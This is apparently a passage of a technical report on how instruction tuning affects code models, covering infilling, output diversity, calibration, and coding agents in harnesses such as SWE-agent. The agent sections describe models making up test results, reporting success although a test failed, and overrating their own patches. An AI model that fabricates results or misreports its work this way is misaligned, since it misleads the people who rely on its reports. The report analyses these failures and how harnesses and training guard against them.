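The DeepSeek results on HumanEval Infilling are unclear because the study contradicts itself. By its scores, the 1.3-billion-parameter model solved about 390 fewer of the 1,033 problems after tuning. But in its problem-by-problem comparison, only the tuned version solved 103 problems and only the base version solved 48, which would be a gain of 55. The 6.7-billion-parameter model has the same conflict. On SAFIM, the two measures agree. The base version of the 33-billion-parameter model solved 9,744 problems that the tuned version did not, and the tuned version solved 238 that the base version did not.

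Tuning lowered most infilling scores and raised all guided completion scores. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model got worse at restoring single lines and much better at writing whole methods for the same classes. Chang and colleagues conclude that tuned models rely more on descriptions in ordinary language and less on the surrounding code.

Tuning probably did not simply erase DeepSeek's ability to fill gaps in code, despite the collapse on SAFIM. If it had, it would be odd that the 33-billion-parameter model lost only 0.4 points on missing ClassEval lines, and that the larger tuned DeepSeek models did worse on SAFIM than the smaller ones.

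The errors suggest that the tuned models have trouble stopping. Two of the researchers sorted 50 failed outputs per model and benchmark by hand. Surplus code accounted for 10% of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's failures on HumanEval Infilling before tuning and 48% after. For the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on SAFIM, the share rose from 10% to 58%. An automatic count over all infilling outputs found a function or class definition in about 1% of the DeepSeek base models' outputs and in 13% to 17% of the tuned models'. The tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen model also showed signs of prose in 25% of its failed infilling outputs.

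On missing methods, part of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's gain from 35.9% to 58.3% came from cleaner output rather than better programming. The same sorting of failures shows that irrelevant text, mostly prose mixed into the code, caused 52% of the base model's failures but only 6% of the tuned model's.

### How much to blame on tuning

The models in this comparison date from 2023 and 2024, and their developers trained them differently. Qwen's developers mixed a small share of infilling examples into the instruction data, according to the *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024). That may be why Qwen lost less than DeepSeek on SAFIM, though the two families differ in many other ways.

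Chang and colleagues also tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model on the two Magicoder datasets. Its average infilling score fell by only about 2%, compared with about 8% for Qwen's official tuned version. The 2% figure is uncertain because the SAFIM score varied between 37% and 51% across checkpoints. On BigCodeBench, another guided completion test, their model fell from 39.7% to 27.9%, while the official one rose to 46.5%. The losses therefore depend at least as much on the tuning recipe as on instruction tuning itself.

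The tuned models' scores also depend on the prompt format. Chang and colleagues used the infilling markers from pretraining, and the tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 57.4% on SAFIM. In *From Completion to Editing*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) prompted the same model in ordinary language, and it scored 38.5%. When they asked it to copy the lines around the gap and then write a corrected version of them, it scored 54.4%. None of this involved further training. The base model scores about 70%, so the tuned model trails it by roughly 12 points even in the best format, and a poor prompt can lower the score by about 19 more.

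*Extending Fill-In-the-Middle with Instructions for Steerable Code Completion* (2025) notes that other studies have found the same weakness. Newer tuned models do better in absolute terms. Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, scored 72.0% on SAFIM when Zhang and colleagues prompted it in ordinary language. But Anthropic does not release base versions of its models, so outsiders cannot tell how much worse tuning made this one.

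### Answers that are too alike

An agent that makes several attempts at a bug benefits only if the attempts differ. Suppose two models each have a pass@1 of 50%. The first has a 50% chance of solving each task, while the second always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest. With ten attempts per task, the first solves 99.9% and the second still solves 50%. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) found in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* that supervised fine-tuning moves a model towards the second case. As they tuned a 2-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, pass@1 kept rising, while pass@K at larger K peaked early and then fell.

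Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss of variety through the released checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 sets of tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Olmo 3 version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
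|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (writes out its reasoning) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The supervised data for Think came from two teacher models. Karouzos and colleagues suspect that this narrow source caused the steep first drop, and they recommend using more teachers. The comparison with Instruct is confounded, though, because Instruct's supervised stage started from the already tuned Think model. More data of the same kind may not help, since *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that variety falls as the number of post-training examples grows. It also found that variety increases with model size in base models but decreases with size after post-training.

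Some of the lost variety is worthless because it came from wrong answers, which differ from each other and from the right one. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the drop in variety remained on HumanEval and 38% on MBPP, another set of short Python problems, so most of the variety lost on short programs came from mistakes. On IFEval, which uses checkable instructions, 83% of the drop remained.

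Which model is better can depend on the number of attempts. Think solved 87.7% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt and Instruct solved 81.2%, but with 16 attempts Instruct led by 98.2% to 95.7%. That lead is only about four problems, so it is weak evidence. Developers who plan to run many attempts per task should compare checkpoints at that number of attempts.

An agent working in a repository can waste all its attempts on one wrong idea. *SWE-Replay* (2026) describes an issue from SWE-bench Verified on which repeated runs kept returning to `message.py`, although the fault was in `utils.py`. The paper's method, which restarts runs from steps that lead to rarely visited files, found the fix. Switching to another company's model may add less variety than expected. In *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026), flagship models from two developers submitted identical patches for up to 37%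 of the issues that both solved. This result is not evidence about tuning, because many of those bugs may have had only one obvious fix and the comparison included no base models.

### Confidence that is too high

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it assigns its answers a probability of 80%. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts N answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

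$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{accuracy}_b - \mathrm{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b. A perfect score is 0, and a model that is always certain but right half the time scores 0.5.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) measured how post-training affects calibration on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 base model had 49.4% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.04. After post-training, its accuracy was 47.8% and its calibration error was 0.48, because its confidence in its answers had risen to nearly 100%. Six smaller Gemma and Qwen models changed in the same way.

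Hu and colleagues use "instruction tuning" to mean all post-training, so their figures do not isolate the effect of the supervised step. The size of the effect also varies between studies. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that tuning raised calibration error by an average of 13 points across six models, and that the chat template added almost three more.

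One likely cause is that supervised fine-tuning pushes the probability of every training token towards 1, even where other tokens would have been just as good. Scoring adds to the problem because, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, most benchmarks give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so optimising for them favours guessing. Label smoothing is a simple countermeasure during tuning. It sets the target probability of the training token slightly below 1 and spreads the rest over the vocabulary. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that it reduced calibration error with a negligible effect on accuracy.

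Coding agents are overconfident about their own patches. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A second agent, running on the same model that wrote the patch, then estimated the chance that the patch was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
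| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Broken tasks may explain some of the failures. But even if 30 of the 100 tasks were impossible, as the audit of SWE-bench Pro suggests, GPT-5.2-Codex would have solved only half of the rest. Kaddour and colleagues reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 points by telling the reviewer to look for bugs. Their result shows that an agent's own confidence is a poor reason to skip the tests, but not that tuning causes the overconfidence, because they did not test base models.

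### Mixing in old data and infilling examples

The most common defence against forgetting is replay, which means continuing to train on the old kind of data alongside the new:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{replay}}$$

Marek and colleagues taught Verilog, a language for describing hardware, to a tuned Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Ordinary tuning lowered its scores on general knowledge and science. They then had the original model generate text from only a start marker, and penalised the new model wherever its next-token probabilities on that text differed from the original's. The weight λ sets how strongly this penalty protects the old behaviour. Adding the penalty almost eliminated the forgetting.

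How well replay limits forgetting depends on the data and the loss. When Marek and colleagues instead replayed pretraining text from Olmo 3 with the ordinary next-token loss, the Llama model forgot more than it did without replay. They think this happened because the model was learning a second unfamiliar kind of text. The penalty on changed probabilities worked equally well with either source of replay data, so it is the safer choice for anyone who lacks a model's original training data.

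Replay can also improve performance on the new task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that small models trained without replay would have needed up to 1.87 times as much new data to perform equally well. For code the factor was only 1.09. In a more realistic test, they tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on recordings of web browsing, and mixing in general instruction data raised its accuracy by up to 4.5%. If half of the training data is replay, the number of updates doubles, which is usually practical when the tuning set is small.

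A developer can protect infilling by including it in the tuning data. Zhang and colleagues tuned the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder base model on 60,000 general coding pairs and 20,000 infilling examples in the search-and-replace format, in which the model copies the lines around the gap and then rewrites them. The tuned model scored 69.9% on SAFIM, about the same as the base model's 70.0%. But when the request to fill the gap was written in ordinary language, it scored 9.8%, far below the official tuned model's 38.5%. The training protected infilling only in the format it used, so developers should tune on the exact format their editor will send.

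The format also affects other skills. Zhang and colleagues found that models got worse at general programming when tuned on the same 20,000 examples rewritten as ordinary requests to complete code, but not when tuned on the search-and-replace version. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) also reports better results from infilling data in a search-and-replace format than in a chat format at the same scale.

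A tuned model that has lost the ability to fill gaps in code can regain it with further training. In *From Output to Evaluation*, Ahmad, Majumdar and Ginsburg (2025) tested the tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder on three versions of HumanEval Infilling. Given plain instructions to fill the gaps, it averaged 25.0%. After training on about a million infilling pairs, it reached 67.6%, slightly above the 65.4% of a base model with the same training. The model may have relearned the task from that much data, so the recovery does not prove that the old skill was still there.

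### Averaging the weights

Developers who have both the base and the tuned parameters can mix them without any training:

$$\theta_{\text{mix}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}$$

Hu and colleagues mostly used a variant of this formula that interpolates along a curve, but the plain average gave similar results. With λ at 0.7, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 33.0% on GPQA's science questions, compared with 31.5% for the base model and 29.1% for the tuned one. Its calibration error was 0.065, compared with 0.320 for the tuned model. The mixed models follow instructions less reliably as λ falls, and they produce more toxic text.

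To recover variety in a model's outputs, Dang and colleagues averaged the weights of an early and a late checkpoint from the same supervised run in equal parts. The merged model regained nearly all of the lost pass@K and had a higher pass@1 than the late checkpoint. Most of their models had 2 billion parameters or fewer, and neither group tested infilling. Still, a merge takes minutes, so it is worth trying before another training run.

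### A separate completion model

The remaining option is to use the base model for autocomplete and the tuned model for requests. Zhang and colleagues note that completion tools built on infilling markers typically use base models already. A small base model can complete code quickly, and developers don't have to find a training mix that preserves both skills.

However, infilling can only add text. Zhang and colleagues planted errors in the lines around each gap, and the 32-billion-parameter base model never restored the correct code because it could not change those lines. Their search-and-replace model did so in 33.0% of cases. Chang and colleagues' results are another reason not to send all completion to the base model. The tuned model usually does better when a comment describes the missing method, and the base model's advantage is in short gaps where only the surrounding code indicates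 what belongs there.

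## Running a tuned model as a coding agent

A chat model can stop after one good answer, but a coding agent may make dozens of tool calls and read their results before its code passes the tests.

### What every turn demands

The invented run on SymPy's `kernS` bug, in which the model's first edit failed and its second one worked, includes all the demands of the loop:

| Demand | In the `kernS` run | A typical failure |
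|---|---|---|
| Hold to the goal | The model keeps working on the crash | It starts tidying unrelated code |
| Write a call the harness can parse | It requests the file in the required format | It describes the command in prose |
| Stop and wait | It ends its turn after requesting the test | It writes an imaginary test result |
| Treat the result as news | It reads the second error as a new problem | It reports success although the test failed |
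| Revise | It moves the faulty line into the `if` block | It repeats the edit that just failed |
| Declare completion | It ends the run once the test passes | It stops before testing, or keeps editing working code |

A made-up test result can do more damage than a malformed tool call. The harness rejects a malformed call, but if it accepts a made-up result, the model bases its next edit on a test that never ran. The harness can prevent this by stopping generation as soon as the call is complete, before the model can make up a result.

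Single-turn instruction data contains no tool results, so the model gets no practice in revising its approach after seeing them. Developers now also train models on recorded agent runs, which provide this practice.

### How small errors add up

Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a single malformed call ends the run. The chance of completing n steps is then

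$$p^n$$

On a 40-step task, a model that is 95% reliable per step finishes 13% of its runs, and one that is 99% reliable finishes 67%. Finishing 90% requires about 99.7% reliability per step. A model can therefore look nearly perfect on a test of single tool calls but fail most long tasks.

Real harnesses tolerate more errors. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes a harness that answers a malformed call with an error message and asks again until it gets a valid one. If each step allows just one retry, and the retry succeeds as often as the first attempt, reliability per step rises from 95% to 99.75% and the model finishes 90% of its 40-step runs.

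Retries help less if one failure makes another more likely. SWE-agent checks the syntax of every edit, discards edits that would break the file and prompts the model to try again. With GPT-4 Turbo, 51.7% of runs had at least one failed edit. An edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but this fell to 57.2% after one failure. The last two figures imply that about 78% of first attempts succeeded, so after a failure the model was less likely to succeed across all its remaining attempts than it normally was on its first. Some edits are harder than others, and the failed attempt stays in the model's input, which may lead the model to repeat it.

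Retries also work only for errors the harness can detect, and a well-formed edit to the wrong function passes every syntax check. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 248 failed runs, and it attributed 52.0% to fixes that were wrong or too narrow and 23.4% to a series of failed edits. Better formatting could have saved some of the runs with failed edits, but few of those with wrong or too narrow fixes.

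### From completing code to correcting it

OpenAI's Codex, released in 2021, was a GPT model further trained on public code. Programmers mostly used it as they would a base model, typing the start of a function for it to complete. Codex did not run the code it wrote, so it received no error messages.

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, put a base model into a loop. They gave Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, a few complete runs in its prompt. Each run alternated between a thought in ordinary language, an action and the result of that action. If A is the set of actions and L the set of all texts, the model chooses its next output from

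$$\hat{A} = A \cup L$$

A thought is an output from L. It changes nothing outside the model and returns no result, but it stays in the input and can guide later actions.

The tasks did not involve programming. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages, the model could search for a page, look up a phrase in it or finish with an answer. It scored 27.4% with thoughts and actions, 25.7% with actions alone and 29.4% with reasoning alone, so access to Wikipedia did not improve its score. Thoughts helped far more in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. With the best of six prompts, the model completed 71% of the games with thoughts and 45% without them. With the worst prompt, it completed only 48% even with thoughts.

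That dependence on the prompt was a weakness. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the ALFWorld results mainly to examples that closely resembled the test task, and found that small changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, could lower the model's performance. On HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues noticed that the model often got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions.

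Fine-tuning did better than prompting on smaller models. On HotpotQA, producing thoughts and actions was the worst of four methods when the 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM were prompted to do it, but the best after they were fine-tuned on 3,000 runs that had ended in a correct answer. The tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model, and the tuned 62-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the largest version of PaLM. This was early evidence that a model can learn to work in a loop from a modest number of examples, at least when it has only three possible actions.

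*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar loop for code. The model writes a program, the harness runs it, and the model explains the code and judges whether it is correct. If not, the model revises it. The loop ends when the model judges the program correct, when the program passes the tests, or after a maximum number of turns. The method needed no training, but its prompts contained worked examples of the debugging steps.

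In one of these examples, a user wants to know which customers have both an order marked "On Road" and an order marked "Shipped". The first database query accepts customers with either status. The second requires a single order to have both statuses, which is impossible, so it returns an empty table. That result shows that the query is wrong. The third query lists the customers for each status and keeps those on both lists.

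The loop improved accuracy by up to 12% on tasks that came with tests. On database queries without tests, where the model had to rely on its own explanation, accuracy improved by 2% to 3% overall and 9% on the hardest questions. The tasks differ, so the gains are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a model corrects itself more reliably when a test provides new information.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) carries lessons from one attempt to the next. After a failure, the model writes a note about what went wrong, and the harness adds it to the prompt for the next attempt. The harness usually keeps no more than three notes, to save space. In ALFWorld, it prompted the model for a note when the model had repeated an action with the same result more than three times or had taken more than 30 actions. Over 12 rounds of attempts, the agent completed 130 of 134 games.

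On HotpotQA, agents that retried without notes never solved a question they had failed on the first attempt. The comparison favors Reflexion, though, because the harness checked each answer against the correct one and gave the model the result, and a user with a new question has no correct answer to check against. For programming, the model wrote its own tests instead, and Reflexion scored 91% on HumanEval, compared with 80% for GPT-4.

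In the spring of 2023, open-source programs such as AutoGPT gave GPT-4 a goal and a list of tools and let it choose the steps. The prompt could now describe the loop in ordinary language instead of demonstrating it with solved tasks. These agents attracted a lot of attention, but they often got stuck repeating the same steps and were unreliable at programming.

### SWE-agent and its successors

Yang and colleagues tried to improve the tools without changing the model. Their system, SWE-agent, has commands for searching a repository, viewing 100 lines of a file at a time and replacing a range of lines. After each edit, it shows the changed part of the file. It also shortens all but the last five results to one line each, and if a command prints nothing, it displays a message that the command ran successfully.

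On the full SWE-bench, GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.47% of the tasks with SWE-agent. It solved 1.31% when it received files that a search program had selected and had to write a fix in one go. The researchers then changed individual parts of the harness and tested each version on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite:

| Harness | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| No example run in the prompt | 16.3% |
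| No search commands | 15.7% |
| No syntax check on edits | 15.0% |
| All earlier results kept in full | 15.0% |
| Whole file shown instead of 100 lines | 12.7% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| No editing command | 10.3% |
| Ordinary command line only | 11.0% |

A three-point difference is only nine tasks, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The result for one-at-a-time search is more informative, because it was worse than having no search commands. The model tended to step through every match until it used up its budget or its context window. With only an ordinary command line, removing the example run lowered the score from 11.0% to 7.3%, so in 2024 even a tuned model benefited from seeing the loop demonstrated.

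Later harnesses took different approaches. *SWE-MILE* (2026) lists several, including RepairAgent, which limits the tools available at each stage of a repair, and Agentless, which replaces the open loop with a fixed sequence of finding the fault, repairing it and checking the repair. Mini-SWE-agent offers only a command line. In 2024, removing SWE-agent's special tools reduced the number of tasks GPT-4 Turbo solved by more than a third. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 could solve nearly all of SWE-bench Verified with only a command line. Even allowing for that benchmark's faults, recent models evidently need much less help to navigate a repository.

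The harness can still affect the results. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from the software company Tessl, compares Terminal-Bench leaderboard entries that all used Claude Opus 4.6. Scores ranged from 58.0% in Anthropic's own Claude Code to 79.8% in the ForgeCode harness. The researchers point out that training can accustom a model to particular tool conventions, so a harness may suit one model better than another.

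Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found much smaller differences in a controlled test of two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks. Changing the harness altered a model's pass rate by at most 8 percentage points, but the number of tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times. Each harness also had its own pattern of failures, which appeared with both models. OpenCode tended to idle and run out of time, while OpenHands-SDK tended to reach its turn limit.

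Fifty tasks are too few to rule out a real difference of several points. The leaderboard comparison may instead overstate the difference, because different organisations submitted the entries and could tune their harnesses to a public benchmark. Someone comparing a model before and after tuning in the same harness should record the tokens used as well as the score.

### Six base models on SWE-bench Verified

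A harness that works well with tuned models can be almost useless with a base model. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, October 2026), a paper by an NVIDIA team, tested six base models on SWE-bench Verified. Each model started from the task statement alone and had one attempt. The last column gives the scores of the developers' own post-trained versions of these models.

| Model family | Base model | After post-training |
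|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.0% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.0% | 79.0% |
| Nemotron Ultra | 0.0% | 70.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 20.2% | 69.2% |
| Nemotron Super | 0.0% | 60.5% |
| Nemotron Nano | 0.0% | 38.8% |

Qwen was the only base model to solve anything, although its post-trained version ranks fourth of the six. Yu and colleagues think the base model was probably more familiar with agent-style text rather than better at programming. That would fit the practice of mixing instruction data into pretraining.

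The study's other experiments show how base models break the loop. The researchers wrote a program that presented the run so far as a plain transcript, with a label before each message, and let the base model continue it. One model often completed the transcript as a document instead of taking its turn in it. When the transcript ended with the label for a tool call, the model continued in prose 47.9% of the time, and in 56% of those cases it also made up a tool result or a message from the user.

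The researchers then added a line stating that the investigation was complete and asking for exactly one edit to the code. Of the outputs that still could not be parsed, 79% repeated this line. Writing the first few characters of the tool call for the model worked better. In a small test, this raised the share of outputs with a usable call from 27% to 50%, and the share that changed the repository from 10% to 27%.

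Asking the base model for a short plan before the call lowered the share of usable calls from 56% to 38%. Writing out thoughts had helped PaLM in ReAct, where the prompt contained complete runs to imitate. Here the plan mostly gave the base model more text to continue.

A score of zero can also come from a fault in the test setup. One model scored 0% when one of the team's servers was overloaded, and 34.7% on a clean rerun. The server had returned nothing for some requests, and the harness recorded these as ordinary failures. After a zero, it is worth reading some of the raw output before drawing conclusions about the model.

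The study does not report which of its aids, if any, the base models had when they started from the task statement, but they apparently had no example run to follow. The zeros show that a bare task statement was not enough for these models, though a better prompt might have got some of them started.

### Taking over at the decisive step

Yu and colleagues wanted to predict which base models would become good coding agents, and a test on which nearly all of them score zero cannot do that. They therefore let stronger models do most of the work. They recorded successful runs by GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, and reran the tests on the code as it stood at different points in each run. Let C be the steps that change code, P≤T the combined changes up to step T, and V the verifier, which gives 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. The decisive step is

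$$T^* = \min\{T \in C : V(P_{\le T}) = 1\}$$

The decisive step in the `kernS` run is the second edit, which moves the faulty line into the `if` block. A base model taking over just before that edit would receive the whole run so far, including the failed first edit and the error it caused, and would have to write the correction itself.

Starting from the decisive step, each base model could take up to three steps of its own, with the opening of each tool call already written for it. The researchers repeated this up to 32 times per task and counted a task as solved if any attempt passed the tests. They used 98 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 120 from DeepSWE, a newer benchmark with original tasks in several programming languages.

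| Base model | SWE-bench Verified, 8 attempts | 32 attempts | DeepSWE, 8 attempts | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68.4% | 83.7% | 37.5% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63.3% | 79.6% | 28.3% | 40.0% |
| Nemotron Ultra | 58.2% | 83.7% | 12.5% | 26.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 52.0% | 63.3% | 17.5% | 25.0% |
| Nemotron Super | 41.8% | 58.2% | 5.8% | 14.2% |
| Nemotron Nano | 18.4% | 35.7% | 1.7% | 2.5% |

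DeepSeek-V4-Pro had solved no tasks when given the task statement, but it found a working fix within eight attempts for more than two thirds of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. Inability to write the code therefore does not fully explain its failure in the ordinary harness. This agrees with the evidence from chat and mathematics that base models have abilities they do not show when given only a request.

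But the test leaves out much of an agent's work, because by the decisive step a stronger model has usually found the right file and worked out the cause, and may have written part of the fix. Multiple attempts also raise the score, so the 68.4% is not comparable with the 80.6% that the post-trained model solves on its first try. Some of the fixes in SWE-bench Verified may also have been in the pretraining data. The much lower scores on DeepSWE could reflect harder tasks, less memorisation or both.

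The team also tried two tests in which the base model does not have to write a fix. One measures how probable the model finds the recorded action at the decisive step. If the action is B bytes long and consists of tokens t₁ to tₙ, its score in bits per byte is

$$\text{BPB} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log_2 p_\theta(t_j \mid \text{earlier text})$$

A lower score means the model assigned the action a higher probability. In the other test, the model has to pick out the recorded action from a set that includes three alternatives that failed the tests. Guessing would score 25%. On SWE-bench Verified tasks, ten base models averaged 50.4%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did best with 59.1%.

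All three tests ranked the ten base models in nearly the same order as SWE-bench Verified ranked their post-trained versions. Rank correlation is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. On DeepSWE runs, it was 0.964 for bits per byte, 0.951 for fixes within 32 attempts and 0.867 for multiple choice. For the base models' HumanEval scores it was −0.394, so choosing a base model by HumanEval would have been worse than guessing. These figures are rough because they come from only ten models.

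The bits-per-byte test predicted the order better when the researchers left out the characters of the tool-call format. This result and Qwen's lead in the first test suggest that a base model's familiarity with the format is a poor predictor of how good an agent it can become.

### What supervised tuning added

The post-trained models came from different companies that used different methods. To compare base models more fairly, Yu and colleagues tuned three of them with the same supervised recipe, using 16.8 billion tokens of NVIDIA's internal data over 1,000 updates, and tested them in the same harness.

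| Base model | Before tuning | After supervised tuning | Developer's post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano | 0.0% | 28.5% | 38.8% |
| Nemotron Super | 0.0% | 53.1% | 60.5% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 20.2% | 61.2% | 69.2% |

This is strong evidence that supervised fine-tuning alone can turn a base model that solves nothing into a working coding agent. The choice of base model also mattered, since the same training left Nano 32.7 points behind Qwen. A model must be able to operate the harness, but that does not make up for weaker programming.

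It is harder to say how much instruction tuning contributes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rise from 0.0% to 80.6% reflects all of its post-training, not instruction tuning alone. The three-model experiment leaves out reinforcement learning, but the paper does not describe the internal data. If that data contained many recorded agent runs, the models may have learned the loop from those rather than from ordinary request-response pairs. The dataset was also far larger than LIMA's 1,000 pairs, and the experiment did not test whether a small fraction of it would have been enough to get the models working in the harness.

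The gap of 7 to 10 points between the last two columns also does not measure the benefit of reinforcement learning, because the developers used different data as well as additional training methods, and some of the public scores come from other harnesses. A better test would tune one copy of a base model on single-turn pairs and another on the same number of tokens from agent runs, then compare the shares of valid tool calls and solved tasks.

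### Coding agents in daily use

Developers now use coding agents on a large scale. Gorinova and colleagues cite a study of 456,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that agents submitted to 61,000 repositories. Acceptance rates ranged from 35% to 64%. Maintainers also reject changes that work, for instance because they don't want the feature, so these rates don't directly measure how often the code was wrong.

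Anthropic has published detailed figures on its own use of Claude. iMasters' *Anthropic admite* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's production codebase in May 2026, up from single digits when Claude Code came out in February 2025. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) cites the company's securities filing, which puts Claude's share of code contributions at over 90% in September 2026. The filing also states that the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, and that engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line.

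Some coding agents do more than write code on request. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model research and development in August. Anthropic defines "led" as being able to complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at the company that month.

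These are the company's own figures, and more code does not necessarily mean proportionally more useful software. Montoro points out that the filing does not define a "contribution", which could be a single line or a whole set of changes. The filing also does not include how much of Claude's code goes into production without human edits.

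## Tuning on recorded agent runs

Developers prepare a model for the agent loop by training it on complete recorded runs of a stronger agent. Each record, called a trajectory, contains the task, every message and tool call, and every result. NVIDIA's supervised tuning turned base models that solved little or nothing into working agents. NVIDIA used internal data, but several other groups have described how they collected and selected their runs.

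### Collecting the runs

The first step is to build tasks whose solutions a program can check. Each task needs a repository with the software it depends on installed, a description of the problem, and tests that fail until someone solves it. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes 2,438 such tasks, built from pull requests in 11 Python projects. Old versions of a project often need old versions of other software, so setting up the environments took about 200 hours of human work and 6 terabytes of storage.

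In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) reversed the order by first installing one recent version of each of 128 projects and then breaking it. A language model rewrote functions, either from their descriptions or with instructions to add an error. A program changed operators and deleted conditions. They also created bugs by undoing old pull requests. A change became a task only if it made at least one passing test fail, and a model then wrote a bug report for it. This produced 50,137 tasks, cost $1,360 and took about 20 hours of one researcher's time.

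Bugs that a model added when asked to were the least useful for training. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 5.7% of SWE-bench Verified after training on 507 runs with these bugs, and between 8.6% and 9.2% after training on the same number of runs with each of the other three types. The differences among those three are smaller than the margins of error.

SWE-Next, by Liang and colleagues, looks for real fixes by running the same tests just before and after a pull request. It keeps the change if at least one test goes from failing to passing and none goes from passing to failing. Only 2,308 of 102,582 candidates qualified, mainly because 74.5% of the candidates did not improve any test result. All changes to a project within the same quarter share one environment, which kept storage down to 639 gigabytes.

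Next, a strong model called the teacher attempts each task. Yang and colleagues allowed 75 steps and $2 per attempt, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 36% of 17,906 attempts. The SWE-Next harness rejects a submission unless the agent has changed some code and run at least one test, so the teacher cannot submit a guess.

Researchers usually keep a run if its final code passes the tests. Liang and colleagues kept runs that had passed the tests throughout, as well as passing runs in which the agent had repaired an earlier failure. The repaired runs give the model in training practice in revising its work.

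Developers also limit how many runs they keep per task. If a teacher solves an easy task in nine of ten attempts and a hard task in one of ten, keeping every successful run gives the easy task nine times the weight. Yang and colleagues kept at most three runs per task after noticing that repeated solutions to easy tasks made the student worse. In one of Pan and colleagues' experiments, a limit of two runs per task did slightly better than keeping all of them.

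### Masking the results

A run consists of a task description d, the model's outputs y₁ to y_T, and the result o that the harness returns after each output. Training minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\sum_t |y_t|}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid d, y_1, o_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

where |y_t| is the number of tokens in output t. This is the loss for single responses with more terms, since each output is now a response to everything before it. Here is a shortened, invented run on SymPy's `kernS` bug, with the value of the loss mask for each part:

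| Part of the run | Content | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Tool descriptions and the failing test | 0 |
| Output 1 | A plan to read the function, and a call that prints it | 1 |
| Result 1 | The source code of `kernS` | 0 |
| Output 2 | The diagnosis that `kern` has no value outside the `if` block, and a call that moves the faulty line and runs the test | 1 |
| Result 2 | "1 passed" | 0 |
| Output 3 | A short closing message and the end-of-turn marker | 1 |

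The model learns to produce the diagnosis in output 2 when the source code is in its context, and the closing message after a test passes. If it were also trained on the results, it would learn to make up test results.

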